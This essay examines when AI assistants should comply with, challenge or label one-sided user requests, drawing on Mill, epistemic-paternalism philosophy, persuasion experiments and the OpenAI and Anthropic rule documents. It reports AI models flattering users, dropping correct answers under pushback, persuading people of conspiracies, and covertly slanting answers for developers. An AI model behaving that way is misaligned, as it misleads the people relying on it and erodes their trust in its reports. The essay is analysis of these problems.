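A user who gives an advance instruction states the aim, so the company doesn't have to infer it. But the loyalist's filter is also an advance instruction. If earlier instructions always took priority, an assistant would have to keep filtering even after he asked it to stop.

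Someone who has asked an assistant to challenge them can still reconsider, because they keep getting evidence, including evidence about whether the challenges are worth having, whereas the loyalist's filter removes the evidence that might lead the loyalist to drop it. This is a reason to make "challenge me" harder to cancel than "agree with me", and it doesn't require anyone to know which beliefs are true. Doing so does favour inquiry over comfort, which the loyalist could reasonably call a bias.

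### When "challenge me" meets "agree with me"

A woman who hasn't yet viewed any flats asks her AI assistant to challenge her before she makes any offer, because she falls in love with places too easily. Three weeks later, the night before offers close on a flat, she writes that she is sure about it and wants the assistant to tell her she is right.

An assistant that always followed her latest instruction would agree with her, and the precaution she took on Sunday would fail on the night it was meant for. An assistant that always followed her earliest instruction would argue with her no matter how much she had learned since. The two messages contain some evidence about what she wants. On Sunday she gave a reason and described Thursday's situation almost exactly, whereas on Thursday she gives no reason and is writing late at night with a deadline.

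So the assistant can reasonably remind her of the earlier instruction and ask what has changed. She might say that she only meant flats above her budget. The assistant then misunderstood her and can drop the matter. Or she might say that she has read the surveyor's report, walked the street after dark with her brother and talked through the price with a friend. In that case she has already tested her view against better sources than the assistant, and some encouragement would do no harm.

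She might also say that she can't bear to think about it any longer. That could be the weakness she was worried about on Sunday, or she could be exhausted after a careful search. The assistant doesn't have to decide which. It can tell her in one sentence that she hasn't seen the surveyor's report, which is the most important gap, and then give her the case for the flat that she asked for. She can still ignore that sentence and make the offer.

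She could have made this easier by saying on Sunday that any cancellation of the instruction should take effect only after a night's sleep. The assistant could then have followed that rule without judging her mood, and she could still have made her offer on Friday morning. But if the deadline had been midnight, the delay could have lost her a good flat. This leaves open whether an assistant should ever overrule users by holding them to such an arrangement while they protest.

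Suppose she asks for encouragement on Sunday, then on Thursday asks for everything that is wrong with the flat. The assistant should tell her at once, without making her explain the change. If the list only makes her miserable, she can go back to asking for encouragement, knowing what that encouragement leaves out.

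## The reply that overruling users is worse

Suppose the woman wants encouragement the night before offers close on the flat, but her assistant lists the flat's defects instead, because the company that made it trained it not to encourage people who sound too sure. The company has replaced her judgement about what she should hear with its own. A defender of the user-directed test can say that this is worse than any harm the encouragement might do, and that the test was meant to prevent it.

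The filter company wanted to make users worry about their tap water. A company that corrects its users on principle also wants to move them towards certain beliefs. The main difference is that it means well, but users can't easily check that, so anyone who distrusts the first company has some reason to be wary of the second.

### Mill on hearing the other side

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for leaving people free to hold and hear any opinion. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, people who never hear their own view challenged come to hold it as a "dead dogma", which they repeat without knowing the reasons for it.

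Mill also held that a person's own good is never enough to justify forcing them to do something, though it is a good reason to argue with them. Part of the reason, as Joshi explains in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, is that people differ so much in their tastes, personalities and experiences that authorities who interfere for someone's benefit will often lack the facts they need to do it well.

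But Mill objected to one-sided inquiry. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna quotes his remark that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". Mill added that someone who can't answer the opposing reasons has no grounds for preferring either opinion. By this standard, the man with the fluoride theory has no right to be confident in it after reading six paragraphs in its favour. McKenna suggests that the standard may be too demanding for one person, but that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society can meet it.

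Mill therefore doesn't support the strong form of the reply, which treats control over an inquiry as empowerment in itself. He thought people could be entirely free to inquire and still know very little. He is much closer to the weak form, which says only that companies shouldn't overrule users.

Mill also imagined a man about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An AI assistant almost always has time to warn the user.

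### The case for keeping evidence from people

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defended some epistemic paternalism in a 1991 paper. Courts often withhold evidence from jurors to make them more likely to reach the truth. Without asking the jurors, a judge may exclude hearsay, details of the defendant's past crimes or testimony about his character, because they might give it too much weight. This breaks a rule Goldman considered that sounds obviously right, that anyone who controls the evidence on a question someone else has to decide should share all of it if doing so isn't much of a burden.

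In a 2013 book, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice more broadly. He argued that people are biased and overestimate their own reliability, so they can't be trusted to correct themselves. *A Puzzle of Epistemic Paternalism* (Aird, 2022) quotes his three conditions for epistemic paternalism: it interferes with people, does so without consulting them, and aims at least partly to make them epistemically better off.

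Some experiments on AI support Ahlstrom-Vij's argument. For example, people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete tool mostly denied that it had influenced them, and warnings didn't help. But the argument shows only that people need outside help, not that whoever steps in will do better.

Joshi notes the philosopher Emma Bullock's objection that we may lack the authority to interfere with other people's inquiries for their own good. His main argument instead concerns what the paternalist would have to know. His example uses characters from a detective game. Mustard knows that Wadsworth committed a murder and wants to convince Peacock of it. He hides from her that Scarlett was seen leaving the mansion that evening, because he thinks Peacock is prejudiced against Scarlett. But Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If she had also learned that Scarlett was at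 the mansion, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in Wadsworth's insurance fraud. Mustard gives Peacock one true belief but, by hiding this fact, keeps her from forming another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover.

The same thing could happen in the fluoride case. Suppose the assistant leaves out the paragraph on the thyroid to keep the man from taking the effect too seriously. He knows that his mother and aunt both had thyroid disease, but the assistant doesn't have that information. The paragraph might have misled him about fluoride, but it would also have led him to get a useful blood test.

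Spillovers also count against avoidance requests. When the man told his assistant to stop suggesting other explanations for his tiredness, he couldn't have known that he would later get out of breath on the stairs. So Joshi's reason for companies not to withhold evidence from users is also a reason for users not to ask them to withhold it.

### Four responses to the same request

People who argue about whether AI should push back often run together four different responses. In the fluoride case they would look like this:

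| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Refusing the task | Won't write a case for the fluoride theory |
| Adding counter-evidence | Writes the six paragraphs, plus a sentence about anaemia and sleep |
| Labelling the output | Writes the six paragraphs and notes that it chose the evidence to support one side |
| Declining to vouch | Writes the six paragraphs but won't tell him he is right |

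Refusing is the most restrictive option, though it isn't always paternalism. On Ahlstrom-Vij's account, interfering with an inquiry means limiting someone's ability to find, gather and assess information in their own way. A librarian who won't write your essay hasn't done that, and neither has one assistant that refuses when many others are available. But if most people relied on a few assistants that all refused, the man would find it much harder to find the case for his theory. The company's motive also matters. Refusing is paternalistic if the company wants to protect him from a false belief, but not if it is concerned only about somebody else.

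Paternalism is clearest when it is covert. An assistant might pretend to comply but write six deliberately weak paragraphs, or give a balanced answer to a one-sided request without saying so. When Leung and Urminsky secretly broadened search results, people changed their beliefs and found the results just as useful. An assistant could probably do the same. But if the man doesn't know he is being corrected, he can't object or decide to take his question elsewhere.

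Adding counter-evidence gives the user more information, so it usually isn't interference. Joshi mentions two exceptions from other philosophers. In Bullock's example, a doctor tells a patient about her condition after she has said that she doesn't want to know. In George Tsai's example, a father doesn't trust his daughter to choose well between law school and a philosophy degree, so he overwhelms her with reasons to study law. He intrudes on her decision even though he uses only rational argument.

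These cases suggest that an assistant may briefly mention something the user didn't ask for, unless the user has forbidden it. The man asked for support and didn't forbid the assistant to mention anything else, so a sentence about anaemia isn't paternalistic. Six paragraphs of rebuttal would be more like the father's campaign. The loyalist did forbid criticism of his party, so an assistant that slipped some into his morning summary would be treating him as the doctor treated her patient. It could still tell him, when he sets up the filter, what the filter is likely to hide.

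A label is different because it describes only the answer. A company can write "I selected these studies because they support your view" without having an opinion on fluoride. The label restricts nothing, and it helps the reader discount the evidence, especially if it includes the number of studies left out. But it may not always work. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complex explanations from an AI or trusted the system more just because it had given an explanation.

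Declining to vouch for a user's belief is a matter of honesty. A barrister will argue that her client is innocent, but she won't swear that she saw him somewhere else on the night of the crime. Her refusal limits what she asserts, and he can still believe what he likes and call other witnesses. One way to tell honesty from paternalism is to consider a case where nothing the assistant said could change the user's mind. An honest speaker would still not say "you're right", though a paternalist would no longer have a reason to withhold it.

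Honesty can be required of an AI system even if, as McKenna assumes, such systems have no beliefs. The requirement can be a rule about output, that the system shouldn't assert something that the evidence available to it counts against. McKenna compares AI systems to the popular image of the ancient Greek sophists, "arguers for hire" who would make a case for any conclusion without endorsing it. But if an assistant has no beliefs, presenting an argument made on request as its own opinion is even more misleading.

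An assistant can follow such a rule and still be helpful. Sharma and colleagues sort assistants' replies into categories, including one for replies that admit uncertainty or suggest consulting a doctor and another for replies that leave the decision to the user. The man could get his six paragraphs with either kind of reply. But models don't yet decline reliably. In the test Hedrih describes, some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same false claim as the user repeated it.

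If an assistant declines to vouch for false claims, the company behind it still has to decide which claims are false, and that gives it some influence. This power is narrower than deciding what people may read or ask for, but it matters more when one assistant answers millions of people.

### One policy for millions of people

Goldman distinguished paternalism by isolated individuals from paternalism by "the state, or any other powerful organ of society", and urged great caution about state control of information. Aird quotes this passage and builds a puzzle from it. Only governments and large companies have the power to suppress misinformation across a whole population, but they aren't well placed to act reliably in people's epistemic interests, so they are the institutions we should least want to practise epistemic paternalism.

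Aird accepts that it can be effective, and cites a study that found sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned fake news sites from advertising. His examples are social media companies and governments during the Covid-19 pandemic, but an AI company with hundreds of millions of users raises the same problem.

Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about a disputed medical question, and each friend has a 90% chance of being right. About 100,000 people will get the wrong answer, but they will know plenty of people who got the right one. Now suppose they all ask the same assistant, which also has a 90% chance of being right and gives everyone the same answer. The average number of people misled is still 100,000. But there is a one in ten chance that all million are misled, and then they won't find the mistake by comparing answers.

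A critic can answer that obedience is also a policy, one that a company chooses and that affects millions of people. The experiments with agreeable chatbots suggest that it makes users less accurate. This is a good point, but the two policies produce different kinds of error. An obedient assistant will back the man who blames fluoride, the neighbour who blames phone masts, and the sister who thinks both are wrong. All three may become too confident, but they can still contradict one another. When an assistant that corrects everyone is wrong, it misleads them all in the same direction. The difference is smaller when most users start out with the same false belief, since an obedient assistant will then reinforce that belief in most of them.

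Training an AI to resist its users can also make it worse at recognising when they are right. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a study of open-weight models, warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable unless the model can still update on good evidence. The tenant who found a real overcharge on the heating bills might then face an assistant that doubts the claim because the tenant is certain of it.

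### What people say they want from AI

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries about how an AI should always behave. 18% said that it shouldn't try to influence users or shouldn't be biased, and only 12 people asked for an AI that influences users.

The objectors gave two main reasons. Many wanted to make up their own minds, and many suspected bias, which some described as Western or "white male eurocentric" and others as "woke/liberal". They blamed the bias on designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. So if an assistant corrects people about politics, at least some are likely to see the correction as the bias they expected.

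The 18% is an uncertain estimate of how many people object to influence as such. It includes people who mentioned only bias, and it may miss people who dislike influence but didn't say so because the survey question didn't mention it. It is also unclear whether these people would want an AI to agree with them. Almost half of all respondents (49%) asked for truthfulness, by far the most common request, while only 5% asked for obedience. Someone who wants the truth and doesn't want to be influenced hasn't said what the AI should do when the truth would change their mind.

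Respondents were also divided about guardrails, the restrictions that companies build into their models. Of the roughly 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest had mixed feelings, many of whom wanted guardrails that a user could override after a warning. One person wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent and was frustrated when the AI refused to role-play. The request called for hostile, one-sided speech but had a good purpose, which a company could easily miss if it judged the request by its wording.

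### Whether pushback changes minds

The evidence suggests that AI can change beliefs that people hold quite firmly, so correcting users could benefit them, even though it takes away some of their freedom. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even in people for whom the theory was an important part of their identity.

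In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a switch, in which someone changes their stance, and a shift, in which they only become more or less convinced. If someone who rates their belief in a theory at 80 out of 100 becomes 20% less convinced, their rating falls to 64. This is a large shift but not a switch, because they still believe the theory.

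AI can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment run after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump, which some Democrats thought was faked and some Republicans thought was an inside job. People who discussed the attempt with an AI for five turns ended up believing these theories 0.38 standard deviations less than people who read a fact sheet or discussed something unrelated. After a second attempt two months later, they were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about that one. The benefit may have carried over because the AI had encouraged critical thinking and caution in addition to rebutting claims.

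PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that such conversations work whether or not people recognise that they are talking to an AI. But people may be easier to persuade when they do know. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People argued back less when they thought it was an AI, apparently because they thought an AI was unlikely to change its mind. Arguing back makes people think of more reasons for their own view, so those who argued less were easier to persuade.

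The AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank when people aimed to persuade it, and it disappeared when they received a one-way message they couldn't answer. Both findings are discouraging for the fluoride case, because the man starts out wanting to win an argument, and a sentence about anaemia at the end of a brief is closer to a one-way message than to a conversation. He might also think the assistant is malfunctioning. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* reports three experiments in which people whose expectations had been met tended to dismiss an AI's contrary suggestions, often assuming it was malfunctioning.

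The conspiracy experiments are also weak evidence about how someone who has just asked for agreement would respond to correction. Their participants had joined a study and talked to the AI they were given. A user who dislikes being corrected can instead close the window and try another assistant, and the users who most need correction may be the first to do so.

A more serious worry is that AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A version without safety restrictions was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it, and the standard version produced very similar results. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy, and their trust in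 AI also rose more. A company that can correct its users' beliefs can therefore also mislead them, and users' ratings won't reliably show which it is doing.

Pushback can do harm even when the company has good intentions. In the Covid-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, a lone AI advocate talked people out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Part of the problem may be that people defer too much to AI. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

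Gentler methods may avoid some of this. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that responsible judgment has to be a person's own work. On this view, a system that hands someone a conclusion replaces their judgment, even if the conclusion is correct. The six paragraphs also replaced the judgment of the man with the fluoride theory, so Elgin's view counts against both the obedient assistant and one that just tells him he is anaemic. An assistant could instead ask him what would make him doubt the theory. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that prompted believers in conspiracy theories to reflect on their uncertainties, and their conviction weakened afterwards.

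In the experiment where GPT-4o argued for conspiracies, it became far less able to promote them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. This restriction applies to what the AI asserts, so it protects users without anyone having to decide what they should believe. But it wouldn't have helped the man with the fluoride theory, because his six paragraphs were already accurate. He would have needed a label or a sentence about anaemia.

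### When other people bear the cost

The charge of paternalism is much weaker when a request could hurt somebody else. Suppose the man decides that fluoride is making his daughter ill too, and asks for an argument against taking her to the doctor to show her mother. An assistant that refuses is protecting the child. The refusal might also save him from a false belief, but it would be justified even if it didn't.

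Mill made a similar distinction. He thought newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for shouting it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By the same reasoning, an assistant should be willing to write a leaflet against fluoridation but refuse to write a message urging neighbours to gather at the home of the engineer who runs the waterworks.

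Most one-sided requests affect other people in less direct ways. McKenna compares his "marketplace of arguments" with the "marketplace of rationalisations" that the philosopher Daniel Williams described in a 2023 paper of that name. Williams starts from Kunda's point that people can believe what they want only if they can find a justification for it. When many people want to believe the same thing, commentators and media outlets compete to supply the justifications, in return for money and status.

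A columnist needs thousands of readers, so that market supplies many justifications for popular beliefs and few for unusual ones. Before AI, nobody could have made a living explaining why the water in one town was making one man tired. An assistant can now justify such a belief in seconds for almost nothing. The justification is also private. Critics can read and answer a columnist's bad argument, but nobody could answer the man's six paragraphs until he forwarded them to his sister.

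Rebuttals have also become easy to produce. The sister can ask her own assistant for six paragraphs on why fluoride isn't to blame, and someone who read both sets might learn something. But people mostly ask for arguments for their own side. McKenna thinks a healthy marketplace would supply a representative sample of the arguments on each side of a question. If 900 people in the town want to blame fluoride and 100 don't, and each asks for a brief and posts it online, there will be nine briefs against fluoride for every one in its defence, regardless of the evidence.

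McKenna's greater fear is that the few organisations able to build and run persuasive AI will come to dominate the arguments in circulation. Letting them decide which arguments are too harmful to write would give them even more control. If a company could refuse any request that might mislead other people, it could refuse to write the campaigner's leaflet on rent control, and its political leanings would influence which leaflets it thought misleading. Harm to others is a good reason to refuse when the harm is serious and likely to fall on a particular person, such as the man's daughter, but a weak one when the worry is only that voters might believe a bad argument.

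In those cases, a label can protect readers without stopping anyone from arguing. If the six paragraphs opened with a line saying that an AI wrote them to support one conclusion, the man's sister would know how to read them, and he would still have everything he asked for. He could delete the line before forwarding the text, but he would know he was hiding something from her.

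## How developers' rules and product designs handle these requests

Rules that a company wrote in advance largely determine whether an assistant adds a label to the man's six paragraphs. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. The US government also has a rule for the AI systems it buys. All of these rules are more lenient toward a slant the user asked for than toward one someone else introduced, so each contains something like the user-directed test.

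### OpenAI's defaults

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by who gave them. A small set of fixed rules comes first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, then those from users. Most of the other rules are defaults of two kinds. A model may drop a "guideline", such as the one against swearing, if the context suggests that the user would like it to, but it may drop a "user-level" default only if someone explicitly tells it to.

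OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity and truthfulness user-level defaults that users can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if a user wants a different factual stance, an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. The change is transparent to the user on the day they give the instruction, but less so to the sister who receives the text or to a user who has forgotten the instruction a year later.

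Most of the relevant rules in OpenAI's Model Spec come under the heading "Seek the truth together". The central rule forbids the assistant from steering users to pursue its own agenda, for example by hiding relevant facts or emphasizing some viewpoints over others. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the assistant to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own best decisions.

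OpenAI's rules allow users to have an agenda, however, and a model should generally argue from any point on the spectrum of opinion if asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the part of the approved answer that OpenAI prints simply makes the case. The approved answer to a request for an argument that Stalin was a good leader also makes the case, but it opens with the fact that his regime killed millions. OpenAI restricts political persuasion mainly when it is targeted. A model can write the campaigner's general leaflet on rent control, but not a message written to exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

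Other rules favour caution. Under the rule against sycophancy, a model shouldn't change the facts in its answer because the user has revealed which answer they prefer. The honesty rule covers omissions as well as false statements, so by default a model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. The user can override this default, but only explicitly.

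OpenAI departs from the user-directed test by giving developers freedom to customise the model's answers. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction and warns that some intentional deception breaks its usage policies, but it generally allows this kind of customisation. The water filter company might therefore be able to run its worried assistant on an OpenAI model. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

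### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI has since changed the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The man's later questions about water filters rest on such premises. A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

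Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can still ask OpenAI's model for a particular perspective, but that the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the revision about reflective aims. In it, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally or aim only for immediate approval, and is just as critical of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think longer, and can raise such points, but shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one already made. An assistant following this advice could mention anaemia to the man, or ask the loyalist whether he still wants his filter,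 and then do what the user chose.

For avoidance requests, the rules on memory may matter most. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section in OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. As Mowshowitz summarises it, a model shouldn't overgeneralise from this context or let it override the details of a request, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. An assistant can silently use its memory that a user is vegetarian to suggest a lentil recipe. But if it silently applies the loyalist's old instruction to drop critical stories, he can't tell that it has filtered his news.

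Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. None of the examples he quotes settles what to do when a user explicitly asks for support and probably also wants the truth.

### Arguing a side and speaking sincerely

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than OpenAI does. Claude should basically never deceive anyone, even with white lies or true statements that create a false impression. The fluoride answer might seem to break this rule, since it misled the man even though every sentence was true.

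But the standard applies only to sincere assertions, in which a speaker claims in their own voice that something is true. An actor who confesses to a murder on stage hasn't lied to the audience, because the confession is a performative assertion, one that both speaker and listener know doesn't directly express the speaker's views. Anthropic also counts persuasive writing and arguing a side on request as performative, so Claude can write the campaigner's leaflet without endorsing rent control.

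The same text can be performative for one reader and sincere for another, depending partly on what each reader knows. The student knows that his brief is material for a debate. The man asked to be proved right, and he will probably read the answer as a finding. His sister never saw his request, so every paragraph looks sincere to her. Claude could address all three cases by stating in the text that it is arguing one side.

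Anthropic also wants Claude to protect people's epistemic autonomy, which is their ability to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and avoid encouraging forms of reliance that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic is concerned about this partly because Claude talks to so many people that a small nudge repeated in every conversation could make a whole society's opinions more alike.

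In the fluoride case, this advice supports including a sentence about anaemia but not a sustained effort to change the man's mind. It gives Claude less guidance about the loyalist, who would say that he is exercising his autonomy by choosing his own news.

### The US government's purchasing rule

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are prompted by the user or "readily accessible" to them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told agencies how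 to write the principles into their contracts and what documentation to request from vendors.

An agency employee can therefore ask for the strongest case for rent control and get it, while a developer can't secretly train the model to favour rent control. This rule is close to the user-directed test, but developers can also pass by being transparent about an ideological judgement. A vendor can do that by disclosing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's message), specifications or evaluations, so a disclosed slant may be acceptable even if no user asked for it.

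The neutrality principle covers only partisan and ideological judgements. If a developer trained a model to favour its own water filters, an agency would have to object on other grounds, such as the truth-seeking principle.

### One request of each kind

The federal rule doesn't apply to private use, so suppose the man with the fluoride theory, the undecided voter and the party loyalist all send their requests through a federal agency's assistant.

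| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prove that fluoride is making me tired" | May argue for it; unclear whether it may leave out anaemia | May argue for it if he knows it is a one-sided case | Must be truthful if he is asking for facts |
| "Write the strongest case for rent control and leave out the objections" | Allowed | Allowed as persuasive writing | Allowed because the user prompted it |
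| "Leave anything critical of my party out of my news" | Allowed; the model may ask him to reconsider | Unclear once he forgets the filter | Probably allowed because the user prompted it |

The rules differ least on the rent control brief. None of them distinguishes the voter from the campaigner, so a model could follow them all and still give the voter a brief that works against his purpose.

The fluoride request is harder to settle under OpenAI's rules. The man explicitly asked for support, but he didn't ask the assistant to hide other causes of tiredness. Users can't override the honesty default by implication, so the assistant should arguably mention anaemia. The example about three-storey buildings suggests otherwise, because that user didn't ask the model to omit objections either. Anthropic's distinction could reconcile the rule with the example. Someone who asks for an argument knows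 that arguments leave things out, whereas someone who asks for proof may expect to learn whether the claim is true.

The rules mostly don't settle how long the loyalist's filter should last. His instruction was explicit when he gave it, and under the 2025 Spec a model should lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant, while considering how much time has passed. But OpenAI doesn't specify when an instruction about someone's news becomes too old, nor does the federal order specify whether a prompt from last year still counts as prompting today's answer.

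Suppose instead that the loyalist never asked for a filter, but the assistant inferred from his complaint about gloomy headlines that he wanted one. OpenAI's rules forbid the model from guessing that he wants a slant. The neutrality principle may not cover this case at all, because no user prompted the slant and no developer intentionally built it in.

Under the Spec, the woman who asked for a challenge on Sunday and encouragement on Thursday would get encouragement, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. The October revision lets the model check whether she would endorse her request on reflection, but that helps her only if she answers honestly late at night. To make Sunday's instruction last, she would need a product that enforces an overnight delay.

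### Whether models follow the rules

Written rules set targets that models may not meet. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI says the tests cover as many of its rules as possible with a small number of scenarios, and reports that its models have improved over time. It says part of this improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release. A small number of scenarios per rule may also miss requests that fall between two rules, such as the fluoride request.

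Tests by other researchers show that models have fallen far short of these standards. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or something illegal. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, but generally did better on other topics. In both areas, Claude often has only the user's account of what happened and little to check it against.

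Models also change their answers when users argue back. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London. Researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers to climate questions, and all 15 models abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using plain disagreement, claims of expertise and made-up evidence as pressure. One of the three models gave way.

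Made-up evidence is especially hard to handle because a model should change its answer when a user supplies good evidence. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reviews a study in which models were more likely to agree with a user who included evidence in the prompt. The researchers recommend that models check such evidence independently. An assistant could check the tenant's heating bills against the published tariff, but it could do little to check the man's report that he felt better after a week of bottled water.

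Companies keep adjusting this behaviour. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering towards people on its free and cheaper plans on 29 October 2026, the day it published its revised Spec.

### Designs that keep the user in charge

A product can do what the user asks and still show how it chose the evidence. An assistant asked for a one-sided brief could write it at once and finish with an offer: "If you're still deciding how to vote, I can compare this with the case against." People who only want the text can ignore the offer. Asking what each brief is for before writing it would be simpler, but it would delay the campaigner, the student and the landlord in order to help the voter, who could type "for a debate" to get past the question.

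A label is much more informative if it includes numbers. When an assistant picks five supporting studies out of twenty, even a careful reader learns almost nothing until he knows how many of the twenty supported the claim. If the label gives that count, he gets the five studies he asked for and most of what he would have learned from a balanced answer.

Enke's experiment offers some support for numerical labels, because showing people a value for each missing number helped them more than reminding them to think about those numbers. But reading a labelled brief is a different task, so this evidence is only suggestive.

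A numerical label is unreliable if the search behind it is poor. Some of the agents that Xiao and Yu tested missed contrary evidence when the user guessed wrong, and a count based on such a search would give the user false precision. A count can also mislead if the assistant gives a tiny survey the same weight as a large trial. The assistant should at least report how it searched, and a company can test those reports without deciding whether fluoride causes tiredness.

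Labels could also cover agreement that users didn't request. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes a proposal that AI agents signal when they adapt their responses to the user and let users adjust how much they adapt. The researchers studied conversations about self-driving cars and note that future work could look at more divisive topics and longer conversations. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* suggests building models that detect when they are mirroring a user and flag responses with excessive agreement. Deciding what counts as excessive is difficult, because an assistant that agrees with everything a well-informed user says may be right every time.

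Offering the other side is more demanding, because the user has to read it. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who heard two opposed AI advocates became more accurate, but a button that produces an opposing brief helps only those who press it. Brenner and colleagues used a less demanding method, cutting students' bias by more than half by first asking them how strong the unseen arguments would be. An assistant could ask the same question at the end of a brief without needing an opinion about rent control, although a user could scroll past the question, which the students had to answer.

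Some users will want a standing setting that asks the chatbot to challenge them. In the Georgia Tech simulation of October 2026, such an instruction removed almost three-quarters of the replies that went along with delusions, which suggests that one sentence can greatly change what a chatbot writes. The effect on people's beliefs might be larger or smaller. Instructions can also have side effects. Telling one of Xiao and Yu's search agents to look for contrary evidence made it less accurate.

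The UNESCO result suggests that a user who turns on a challenge setting may still get the answer he prefers by objecting once or twice. A useful test would therefore measure whether the model maintains its challenge through several rounds of pushback, and whether it still changes its answer when the user gives a good argument.

The loyalist is unlikely to turn such a setting on. Companies could turn it on by default and let users switch it off, which would reach more of the people who need it. Whether they should is part of the dispute over overruling users, though users are overruled very little if they can switch the setting off in one click.

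### Amended versions of the test

These rules and designs suggest several ways to repair the user-directed test. Under one based on the federal rule, an AI is empowering if the user asked for its slant or can readily find out about it. This version is even more permissive than the original. The water filter company's assistant could keep frightening people about their tap water and still pass if the company published the assistant's instructions on a page that few customers open.

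OpenAI's March explanation suggests a test of explicit direction, which an AI passes only if the user clearly requested any slant in its answer. An assistant fails if it filters information because it took a passing complaint as a request. The test is an improvement for people who never wanted agreement, but it makes no difference to the man with the fluoride theory, because he clearly asked to be proved right.

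Under a test based on Anthropic's distinction, the user must set the objective, the assistant must be honest in everything it asserts in its own voice, and both sides must recognise any advocacy as advocacy. This test would reject an assistant that told the man he was right, but it would also reject some useful requests. Suppose the student asks an assistant to hide one false claim in each practice brief, without telling him which, so that he learns to check his sources. The assistant presents the false claim as sincere, and he can't tell that it isn't until he catches it. He is better at spotting errors by the end of term, so the assistant has empowered him even though it fails the test.

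The October 2026 Spec suggests giving the user a chance to reconsider. The assistant tells him what he may be overlooking, asks whether he wants to go on, and follows his decision. The loyalist is the counterexample, since he can hear the warning, keep his filter and still grow more confident in his party for no good reason.

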